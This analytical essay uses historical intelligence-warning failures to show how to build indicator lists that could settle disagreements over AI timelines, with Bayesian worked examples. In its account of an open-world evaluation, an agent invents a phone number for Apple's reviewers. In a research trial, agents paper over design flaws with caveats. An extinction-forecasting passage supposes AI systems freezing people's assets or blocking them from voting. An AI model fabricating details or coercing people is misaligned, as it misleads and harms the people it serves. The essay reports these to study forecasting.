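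One-sided reporting was a bigger problem than the silly entries. Moscow asked its officers only for signs of attack, and an officer who sent nothing looked idle. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They still reported the alarming details that the instructions called for, and headquarters took the reports as confirmation. RYaN shows how a working hypothesis like Patton's can seem confirmed when nobody is assigned to argue against it.

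The KGB also had something like the machine Patton's colleagues had imagined. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, described a Soviet computer model that used 40,000 weighted factors to score Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Patton's worry about uncertain weights applied to all of these factors. The model's users considered a score of 60 safe, but by 1984 the score had dropped to 45.

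In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert. Historians still dispute how close this came to disaster. No attack came, but someone who is sure of the threat can treat a quiet year as a sign that the enemy is hiding its preparations well.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

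The United States and Britain began warning of a Russian attack on Ukraine about three months before it came on February 24, 2022. Much of the build-up was visible to anyone with satellite pictures. On February 18, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe estimated Russian forces in and around Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000, up from about 100,000 at the end of January. Field hospitals appeared near the border the next day, which *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* counts as the last, tactical warning. The hospitals were a better indicator than the tanks because a government that is bluffing wants its tanks to be seen but has much less use for field hospitals.

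France and Germany saw much the same build-up and doubted that Russia would invade. Ikani (2025) reports in *Beyond the Binary* that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to make the long journey out by road. Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defense staff, told *Le Monde* that March that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. This is very close to the reasoning of analysts in 1973, and like them, the French were right about the cost.

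The allies also had doubts because American intelligence had failed before. The American warning about Iraq's weapons had been wrong two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul had surprised Washington only months before. Ikani quotes a French insider who said that American intelligence was "not considered to be a naturally reliable source". Washington shared much of what it knew, but its allies could not check every source, so they judged the warning partly by who was giving it.

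The Americans also got some things wrong, as many of their officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Their correct warning did not stop the invasion. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* counts it as a success by any fair measure, but argues that the policy response never matched the warning's clarity or urgency.

### The Hamas attack of October 2023

On October 7, 2023, fighters from Hamas and allied groups broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had known the outline of the plan, which it called Jericho Wall, for more than a year. Members of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative", according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*.

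The Israeli military published investigations in February 2025 that found its officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, and had considered a mass ground assault unrealistic. The domestic security service, Shin Bet, published its findings a week later. It had received versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated either as a threat that Israel should prepare for.

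On the night before the assault, Hamas members in Gaza switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Shin Bet sent an alert at about 3 a.m., some three and a half hours before the assault. But Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, and senior officers who discussed the new signs that night did not put the border forces on full alert.

The theory that Hamas was deterred made an exercise seem the more likely explanation, and the earlier activations were taken as a precedent. These two errors reinforced each other. The organizations that had failed conducted both investigations, so their admissions of fault are more convincing than their attempts to blame others.

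### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about a coming attack is nearly always ambiguous, and the people who judge it have good reasons to hesitate. Reforms do not remove these problems, and each has a drawback. Collecting more information brings in more noise, warning more readily raises more false alarms, and colleagues soon learn to discount anyone appointed to argue the opposite case. The reforms then decay in quiet years. Betts thought governments could improve their odds a little but should also plan on being surprised.

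Later events fit this rather well. The American post-mortem on the 1973 war, released that December, recommended a systematic way to present devil's advocates' views. Just before Greece's military ruler backed a coup in Cyprus in July 1974, American analysts advised that there was no immediate cause for concern. Shryock wrote that they may again have reasoned that the move would not happen because it would be irrational. The Agranat Commission also wanted more room for dissenting opinions, but fifty years later Israeli officers dismissed Jericho Wall.

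One reply to Betts is that the sample is skewed. Scholars mostly study disasters, because successful warnings often stay secret or leave nothing to study. If a warning leads a government to mobilize and the enemy then calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Even if some failures are inevitable, they may not be the usual result, and a collection of famous failures cannot show how often warning works.

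Ikani objects to the words "success" and "failure" themselves. *Beyond the Binary* uses five grades, from full success to complete failure, to rate a warning on each of three questions: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the people who could act, and whether those people took it seriously. A warning can fully succeed even if the attack goes ahead, as long as leaders received it in time, understood it and accepted that they had to consider a response.

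On this scheme, Czechoslovakia in 1968 scores fairly well on analysis and communication but badly on reception. The American warning in 2022 did well on all three in Washington but failed on reception in Paris and Berlin. In Korea in 1950 the analysis was wrong, so a better reporting chain would not have helped. The grades are loose, since Ikani separates a "near success" from a "moderate" one by words such as "minor" and "noticeable". The three questions are more useful than the grades because they show which part to repair. Reception is the hardest part for a list meant to persuade both believers and skeptics.

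### Missed attacks and false alarms

Even a good indicator list produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a hypothetical country checks its list once a month and faces an attack in one month out of 200. Its analysts sound the alarm when enough indicators match. With a sensitive rule, they catch 90% of the attacks but also sound the alarm in 10% of the quiet months. With a strict rule, which requires more matches, they catch 60% of the attacks and sound a false alarm in only 1% of the quiet months. Over 2,000 months with 10 attacks, they would catch 9 attacks and sound 199 false alarms under the sensitive rule, compared with 6 attacks and about 20 false alarms under the strict one.

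| | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 9 | 6 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 199 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 96% | 77% |

The strict rule produces 179 fewer false alarms than the sensitive rule but misses three more attacks, so the sensitive rule is better only if a missed attack does more than about 60 times the damage of a false alarm (179 divided by 3). A nuclear attack plainly does, but ministers could reasonably hesitate when responding to an alarm means calling up reservists and halting much of the economy, as an Israeli mobilization would have in 1973.

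This calculation leaves out that people stop reacting after the fiftieth false alarm, and then the sensitive rule no longer protects anybody. Sadat repeatedly threatened war in the two years before he started one. CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) lists fears of crying wolf, upsetting a group's consensus and annoying superiors among the reasons analysts keep quiet.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how rare the event is. If attacks came in half of all months, only 10% of the sensitive rule's alarms would be false, with the same list. Similarly, AI believers and skeptics could agree completely on how accurate a list is and still disagree about whether a particular alarm is probably true, because their prior odds differ.

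### Errors to check a list against

Most of these errors can be built into a list before anyone has observed anything, so its authors can look for them while drafting.

| Error | Where it happened | What to check in an AI timeline list |
|---|---|---|
| A theory that absorbs every sign | Korea 1950, Israel 1973 and 2023 | Can each camp name a result that would make it change its forecast, as well as its explanation? |
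| A list built to confirm | Operation RYaN | Does the list include events that would count against the fast scenario, and do observers get equal credit for reporting them? |
| Normalized alarms | Egypt's yearly exercises, the SIM cards in Gaza | Is there a record of earlier occurrences and what followed, and a stated difference that would make the next one count? |
| Indicators that show capability but not intent | Korea 1950, Czechoslovakia 1968 | Does each entry on what AI can do have a companion entry on what companies and users decide to do with it? |
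| Warnings that nobody acts on | Czechoslovakia 1968, Ukraine 2022 | Who receives the result, and what have they agreed in advance to do or concede? |

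## Finding events that the two camps expect differently

An indicator list needs events whose chances of happening within a few years look different to believers and skeptics. Finding them is the first step in designing a list, and the hardest, because the camps disagree far more about the 2030s than about next year. In July 2025, people from both camps met at a workshop and looked for a strong near-term disagreement but did not find one.

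### The 2025 workshop

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted the meeting behind closed doors for a day and a half. The guests were AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Kapoor both attended. The group discussed AI research automation, which means using AI to do some or all of the work of building better AI.

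They largely agreed about the present. AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI did hours of work in 30 minutes. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. They also broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and worth preparing for.

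They disagreed about how likely it was. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote in the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, that participants easily talked past each other because they had different mental models of how automation would proceed. The report describes four of these models.

In the explosion model, AI at first does a small part of the research and raises productivity by perhaps 20%. This research produces better AI, which does more of the work and multiplies productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks can't be automated for a while, but faster research soon solves this, and human involvement drops toward zero.

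The fizzle model also starts with AI doing more and more of the research. But each round improves AI too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off fairly early even though AI does most of the research.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a system helps less and less because the other parts come to take up nearly all the time. In this model, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot devise new research programs or operate data centers. People still do that work at human speed, so overall progress stays manageable.

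In the expanding pie model, automation keeps exposing new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research may move very fast, but people remain central to it. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of this model and of Amdahl's law from a post by Kapoor, so at least one leading skeptic should find the skeptical options fair.

Participants also disagreed about the world outside AI companies. Some found it self-evident that an AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other things too. Others expected it to need expensive new data for each field. The answer depends largely on how much data an AI needs to learn a new task, and on whether it can practice in simulation or must wait for the results of one real experiment before designing the next. If learning stays slow, AI companies could automate their own work well before anyone else feels much effect.

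### What the workshop proposed to watch

Participants generated and ranked a long set of possible indicators. Toner and colleagues published a selection in three groups.

| Group | Examples | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI abilities | Finishing long tasks; handling messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly | May give early notice; useful for other purposes too | Hard to measure; do not measure research automation itself |
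| Benchmarks (standard tests) of AI research skills | Engineering; running experiments; having ideas; setting strategy | May give early notice; produce repeatable numbers | Differ from real work; hard to design for the higher skills |
| Signs inside AI companies | Spending; hiring; size of tasks given to AI; gap between internal and public models; researchers' impressions | Reflect real use; measure the question directly | May come late; hard to collect consistently; may reveal trade secrets |

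The four research skills can be ranked from engineering at the bottom to strategy at the top. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two, and data on them may become available only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggested measuring how long AI takes to progress from the first skill to the second and third, which may hint at when it will reach the fourth. Skeptics have little reason to accept this extrapolation, because they think the higher skills are a different kind of work.

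Some signs inside companies are more promising. A company could disclose how it divides computing power between experiments designed mainly by AI and those designed mainly by people. That ratio would show how far its leaders trust AI's research judgment. Hiring figures are weaker evidence, because in a fast takeover a company might sideline its researchers before it changed its hiring.

Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but it did not mention this in the 81-page system card, its formal description of the release.

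Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can finish, measurements of how fast AI research is progressing, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. They did not show how differently the two camps expected each indicator to turn out. Both camps expect AI to handle longer tasks, for instance, so that indicator would do badly on the validation check unless someone specified a length that only believers expect by a given date.

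The workshop's most discouraging finding was that each camp holds assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. Toner and colleagues give an example from each side. A skeptic might point out that AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, and a believer could reply that the models only lack good software tools and will catch up once they have them. A believer might point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and a skeptic could reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means AI will reach its next obstacle sooner. Either reply may be right, but both would be easier to test if the believer said when the tools should arrive and the skeptic said which task AI will fail at next.

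### The joint statement

Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent the workshop trying to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were "all quite surprised when the effort failed". Carlini then brought the two teams together and drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

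These are the dated predictions that both teams signed.

| Date | Shared prediction | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028 | A single AI system matches or beats human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5 | "Possible" |
| Before 2029 | Strong AGI does not arrive | Probable, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" |
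| Early 2029 | The world looks basically as it did in 2025, people still do most jobs, and AI cannot independently discover new science | Probable |
| By 2029 | AI is still not dependable enough for high-assurance settings | "Possible" |
| End of 2029 | AI still cannot reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website | None of them would be "that surprised" |

Three of the five predictions are only that something could happen, so neither outcome would prove them wrong. The predictions for early 2029 are bolder, and AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 already cast doubt on the one about new science.

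The first prediction describes benchmark saturation, when AI systems score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes them. Both teams think this may well happen soon, so it would hardly distinguish their views. They disagree about what it would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests measure real work poorly, so a superhuman score at fixing software faults would not show that AI can replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team agrees there is a gap but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

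The teams' separate predictions in Asterisk are further apart. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They concede that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. This is a fair test, but it would give no warning before strong AGI arrived.

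A footnote contains a better candidate. The *AI 2027* team thinks that failures like the botched flight booking will plausibly end within five years and probably within ten, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take much longer. An unreliable booking agent in 2029 would fit both views, but one in 2035 would count against the believers, and a reliable one in 2030 should count against the skeptics.

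The statement ended with a promise that the two teams were working together on metrics to distinguish between the futures they expect. A related project has since appeared, though without any authors from the *AI 2027* team. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) proposed giving an AI system one long, messy, real task and studying closely what it does. The coauthors include Narayanan, Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who were all connected with one side or the other of the earlier discussions. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed avoidable human help once, after forgetting where it had stored some credentials, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking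 whether Apple had finished its review.

Forecasters may also change their views while a list is being designed. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the *AI 2027* team judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. It had also changed its forecasting model, which lowered the predicted probability of very fast takeoffs. A list maker should therefore ask both camps for new, dated forecasts rather than rely on those published a year or two ago.

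### Writing a fast and a slow scenario

One way to find candidate events is to write out the future each camp expects and list where the two differ. Newman did this in January 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, before helping to write the workshop report.

In Newman's slow scenario, AI becomes very good at self-contained problems with clear right answers and improves little at anything else. AI companies use it wherever they can, but it only doubles the speed of researchers looking for new breakthroughs. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some large companies, but the overall order of things is much the same.

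In the fast scenario, AI systems generate good training data for their successors, so computing power can substitute for scarce data and talent. AI tools run huge numbers of experiments, and some succeed by luck even while human creativity still limits progress. Further breakthroughs let AI learn continuously and keep its own notes.

Comparing the two gave Newman about ten indicators that the public could observe. They include:

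- gains in reasoning that spread beyond mathematics, science and code
- AI that finds the information it needs in a company's own files
- greater resistance to tricks and scams
- users who leave AI to work on longer and longer tasks
- adoption by ordinary workers as well as enthusiasts
- at least one fundamental new technique a year

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

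One person can use this method in a few days. However, one person also wrote both scenarios, so neither camp had agreed to them. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but left it off the public list because outsiders might not be able to see the answer.

A commenter on the essay addressed this gap, giving about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's research staff as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter suspected that even this would not change Newman's forecast for 2030 much. A second commenter doubted that AI short of AGI could more than double the speed, because progress depends on computing power and on senior researchers' judgment. After a long exchange, the two agreed on their cruxes, the questions whose answers would substantially change their views. One was whether scaling up existing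 methods would automate most of the software engineering at AI companies. The other was whether fast, cheap engineering would then greatly speed up the research.

Newman's essay had not isolated that second crux, and it took two people who disagreed to find it. The first crux now looks largely settled in the believer's favor, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but the second is still open.

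### Mapping which milestones come first

A second approach is to look for milestones that would make many others easier to reach. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) calls these milestones canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. To find them, experts list the milestones on the way to some large change, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it would make easier. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries.

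For the first step, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts, mostly in machine learning and computer science but also in fields such as psychology and animal cognition. The interviewers asked what deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could not do, because listing the steps to human-level AI would have taken the experts outside their expertise. The answers yielded 34 milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, as an illustration, and found two candidate canaries. One was "symbol-like representations", the ability to break what the system perceives into abstract, reusable parts, and the other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, update it and use it in new settings.

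Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, added a third candidate, the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions. They also allowed a canary to be a bottleneck, a single milestone that must be reached before an important one can be. Their example was election manipulation. If voters stop talking to automated accounts once they notice the accounts are machines, better language skills would remove that obstacle. Progress in a skill such as recognizing the sentiment of a text might give early warning.

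The record of these examples is mixed. The 2020 list of unmet milestones included grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about images, and mathematical reasoning. AI systems now do all four well. On the map, grammar, mathematics and flexible memory all depended on symbol-like representations, but they did not arrive together. In their 2026 report, Toner and colleagues still listed the ability to accumulate knowledge and skills over time as missing. Either AI reached the first canary, symbol-like representations, without anyone noticing, or it reached grammar and mathematics by another route. It is hard to tell which, because observers had no agreed way to detect such representations inside a system. The election example was no better as a warning, since general-purpose language models gained many language skills at about the same time.

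Flexible memory has remained a more useful indicator. Newman's fast scenario needs AI that learns continuously, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that learning from the real world will be slow, so the two camps should expect different dates for flexible memory.

Cremer and Whittlestone favored a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they thought wasted monitoring was better than a missed warning. They did not design canaries to settle disagreements, and they suggested a vote if experts could not agree on a single map. For a list that both camps must accept, having each camp draw its own map and comparing the arrows would be more useful. Believers would draw a thick arrow from automated engineering to automated research judgment, and skeptics would draw a thin one or none. Any milestone at the far end of an arrow that the camps draw differently is a candidate indicator.

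### Building trees of conditional questions

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic form of interview. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting many kinds of events. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

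In an interview of about an hour, each participant first gave a probability for the ultimate question. The participant then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and that would greatly change this probability. The interviewer asked for the new probability if the event happened, then moved to a later date and asked for a further event, assuming that the first had occurred. The result is a tree in which each branch shows how far one event would move the forecast. Participants could win $1,000 if their interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

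The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate how much they would learn from each. They then compared a selection with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, so popularity is evidently a poor guide to which questions would change minds. The popular "human-machine intelligence parity" question, which is defined by exams, would have removed only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 1.68% for a question on revenue from deep learning. Even the best question, on large-scale deaths caused by AI, would have removed only 6.34%.

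Only eight raters took part, and they made difficult judgments quickly. The researchers had also hoped to interview people with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low estimates of risk. Most of the experts they ended up with saw high risk, and they chose the three superforecasters partly to make up for this. Anyone who repeats the exercise for AI timelines should recruit the skeptics first.

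The direction of an update can also be surprising. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems froze many people's assets, kept them from voting or restricted their lives in similar ways. A reader asked whether such a shock might instead frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another of its studies, a series of AI disasters would have made the worried participants less worried, for much the same reason. An interviewer should therefore ask whether an event would raise or lower someone's estimate, and why, before asking by how much.

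That other study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought worried and unworried forecasters together. It found that the questions that mattered most to each group were largely different, and that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes. Both studies were about extinction, so capabilities could matter much more to a forecast of when strong AGI will arrive. Still, the lack of overlap suggests that a single indicator may not work well for both camps. A list may need some entries chosen mainly to move believers and others chosen mainly to move skeptics.

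*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points to a deeper difficulty: people who disagree often see the world differently. If so, a shared set of questions may leave out the considerations that matter most to one side. Letting each camp build its own tree would help, but it would add work to an already demanding process. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

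Researchers can also use the three methods in sequence. Each camp writes its own scenario, both camps mark the arrows they disagree about, and an interviewer then asks each camp what it would conclude if the milestone at the end of a marked arrow arrived by a given date.

### A worked example: Amdahl or explosion?

Suppose a list maker wants the earliest observation on which the Amdahl and explosion models differ. If AI does a share *f* of the research work and does it *s* times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by

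overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In Newman's example, AI does half of someone's work ten times faster, which raises overall productivity by a factor of about 1.8. Even if AI did that half 1,000 times faster, the factor would stay just below 2, because the other half would take as long as before.

The same formula holds in the explosion model at any moment, but the models differ in whether *f* keeps growing. At a hypothetical AI company, 60% of research time goes on engineering and 40% on judgment, such as choosing questions, interpreting odd results and abandoning dead ends. AI takes over only the engineering in the Amdahl model, but later takes over the judgment too in the explosion model.

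| Stage | AI's speed | Share done by AI (Amdahl) | Overall speed-up (Amdahl) | Share done by AI (explosion) | Overall speed-up (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 30% | 1.4× | 30% | 1.4× |
| 2 | 10× | 60% | 2.2× | 60% | 2.2× |
| 3 | 100× | 60% | 2.5× | 80% | 4.8× |
| 4 | 1,000× | 60% | 2.5× | 95% | 19.6× |

The models are identical through stage 2, when AI does all the engineering and research has more than doubled in speed. A believer could take that speedup as the start of an explosion, and a skeptic as what Amdahl's law allows. The difference is obvious by stage 4, but that is too late for a warning.

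The overall speed-up is also a poor way to detect the first difference between the models. Suppose that just after stage 2, with AI working at 100 times human speed, it learns to do one kind of judgment that used to take 5% of research time. The overall speed-up would be 2.8 instead of 2.5. Outsiders could hardly detect a 14% difference in the pace of research, and even the company might attribute it to an unusually productive quarter. But a direct trial could show that AI had gained a new ability. The earliest observation on which the models differ is therefore AI's first reliable success at research judgment after it has mastered the engineering. The story in *AI 2027* depends on the same step.

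Kirgis and colleagues have already run a suitable trial, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers.

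The agents did all the engineering without human help, and both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of fixing the design. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. A repeat of one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all of the same failures.

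Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and companies have since released stronger AI models. Even taken at face value, the result does not favor the Amdahl model much, because it describes stage 2, which occurs in both models. The useful indicator is the outcome of repeat trials with new papers and newer AI models over the next few years. The Amdahl model implies that AI will keep failing these trials while the engineering keeps getting faster, so success would count heavily against it.

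But success alone would not prove the explosion model, because the workshop described two other models. The validation check shows what else the list would need.

| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all of today's research engineering | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| AI passes repeated trials of today's research judgment | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
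| People keep moving into new kinds of research work | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Research keeps accelerating after AI takes over the judgment | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

The second row distinguishes Amdahl's law from the rest, and the third does the same for the expanding pie. Only the fourth distinguishes explosion from fizzle, and it comes last. A shortage of computing power could produce a fizzle even if AI's judgment were excellent, because good ideas would have to wait for machines to test them.

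The trial also needs an indicator from inside the companies, because their best models may be well ahead of the ones outsiders can test. The share of computing power that goes to AI-designed experiments would work, since a company that trusted AI's judgment would presumably start paying to run the experiments it designed. If that share rose sharply while public models kept failing the trial, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the companies had already passed stage 2.

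## Calculating how far each indicator would move each camp

Before adding an indicator to the list, a list maker can estimate how far it would move each camp. Each camp supplies three numbers: the probability that the fast scenario is true, the probability of seeing the indicator if it is, and the probability of seeing the indicator if the slow scenario is true instead. Bayes' rule then gives the probability each camp should assign to the fast scenario if the indicator appears.

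### A worked example

Suppose the indicator is that by the end of 2028 AI passes repeated trials of research judgment, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues ran. In this illustration, skeptics give the fast scenario a 5% chance and believers give it 60%. Skeptics put the probability of AI passing at 90% in the fast scenario and 10% in the slow one. Believers put it at 80% and 40%. Their figure for the slow scenario is higher than the skeptics' because they think AI could well learn research judgment even if everything else goes slowly.

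The arithmetic is easier to follow if each camp imagines 1,000 possible futures and sorts them.

| | Skeptics | Believers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast futures in which AI passes | 45 | 480 |
| Fast futures in which it does not | 5 | 120 |
| Slow futures in which AI passes | 95 | 160 |
| Slow futures in which it does not | 855 | 240 |
| Chance of the fast scenario if AI passes | 45/140 = 32% | 480/640 = 75% |
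| Chance of the fast scenario if it does not | 5/860 = 0.6% | 120/360 = 33% |

The camps start 55 points apart, and either result would narrow the gap. If AI passes, the skeptics would rise 27 points and the believers 15, leaving them 43 points apart. If it does not, the believers would fall 27 points and the skeptics about 4, leaving them 33 points apart.

The gap in percentage points can be misleading, though. The believers' odds on the fast scenario start at 28.5 times the skeptics' odds. That ratio falls to about 6 if AI passes and rises to about 86 if it fails. A failure therefore brings the two camps closer in points but makes the skeptics harder to persuade. A skeptic who has dropped from 5% to 0.6% would need another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to get back to 5%.

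The result depends most on the skeptics' answer for the slow scenario. If they had said 30% instead of 10%, the ratio would have been 3, and a pass would have moved them only to 14%. If they had instead lowered their other answer by the same 20 points, from 90% to 70%, the ratio would have been 7, and a pass would have moved them to 27%. An interviewer should therefore spend most of the time on the scenario in which the event would be a surprise.

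### Checking the numbers

Each camp's expected belief after the result has to equal the belief it started with. The skeptics think there is a 14% chance of ending at 32.1% and an 86% chance of ending at 0.6%, which averages to 5%. The believers think there is a 64% chance of ending at 75% and a 36% chance of ending at 33.3%, which averages to 60%.

This must hold because the result only sorts the futures into two piles. The skeptics began with 50 fast futures in 1,000, and they still have 50 afterward, 45 in one pile and 5 in the other. Someone who expected their estimate after the trial to average 10% would already have good reason to estimate 10% today.

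Interviewers can also use the rule to catch inconsistent answers. Suppose a skeptic gives the fast scenario a 5% probability, then says that an indicator is 40% likely to occur and would raise that probability to 20%. The 40% chance of moving to 20% contributes 8 points to an average that should be 5, so the skeptic's probability if the indicator fails would have to be negative. The skeptic has to revise one of the three numbers, and working out which one is often the most useful part of the interview.

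It also follows that people with low estimates cannot expect to move much. A skeptic at 5% can assign at most a 10% chance to later reaching 50% or higher, however open-minded they are.

Neither camp expects its own belief to move, but both can expect the gap to shrink because each expects the other camp to move. The skeptics think a pass is unlikely, so they expect the believers to end up at about 39% on average. The believers think a pass is likely, so they expect the skeptics to end up at about 21%. These expectations conflict, so the two camps could bet on the outcome.

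A benchmark that both camps expect AI to saturate would barely move either camp when AI saturates it. If the probability of saturation is 95% in the fast scenario and 90% in the slow one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Saturation would then raise the skeptics' probability of the fast scenario from 5% to 5.3% and the believers' from 60% to 61%. A failure would move them more, taking the believers down to 43%, but both camps think a failure is less than 10% likely.

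### Indicators that repeat one another

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the indicators are independent within each scenario, meaning that someone who already knew which scenario was true would learn nothing about one indicator from seeing another. Five weak indicators with a ratio of 2 each would then have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32, enough to take a skeptic from 5% to 63%. If all five are readings of a single signal, the combined ratio is still 2, and the skeptic should move only to about 9.5%.

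Five coding benchmarks provide little more evidence than one, because a single new model may pass all of them in the same week. The Air Force's early list had a similar fault, because it counted early training and final inspections separately for each branch of the forces.

Forecasters can avoid double-counting related indicators by estimating the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have occurred. Suppose AI would pass the first coding test with 80% probability in the fast scenario and 40% in the slow one, a ratio of 2. Once it has passed, both camps might give it a 98% chance of passing the second test in the fast scenario and 96% in the slow one. The second test then has a ratio of only 1.02, so the combined ratio is 2.04, instead of the 4 that would result from counting each test separately at a ratio of 2.

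This becomes tedious with twenty indicators. A simpler method is to group related indicators and ask for one forecast per group, such as the chance that AI passes at least four of the five tests by a given date. Analysts can also draw a causal Bayesian network, a map of how events influence one another, with probabilities attached. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes software funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, for building such maps collaboratively.

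Indicators from different sources are closer to independent. An AI might pass a trial of research judgment because the trial was too easy, and a company might spend heavily on AI-designed experiments because doing so is fashionable. A skeptic who wanted to dismiss both indicators would need a separate explanation for each.

### Two scores for ranking candidates

A long list of candidates is easier to rank if each has a single number. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024) used two such scores. In its notation, U is the ultimate question that people disagree about, and C is a possible crux.

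Value of information measures how far one person expects the answer to C to change that person's own belief about U:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* lies from an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The score is zero if the belief does not change, and large if something that looked nearly impossible becomes likely. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. They also divided each score by the maximum possible, which is the score for learning the answer to U itself. The resulting percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty about U that learning the indicator's outcome should remove.

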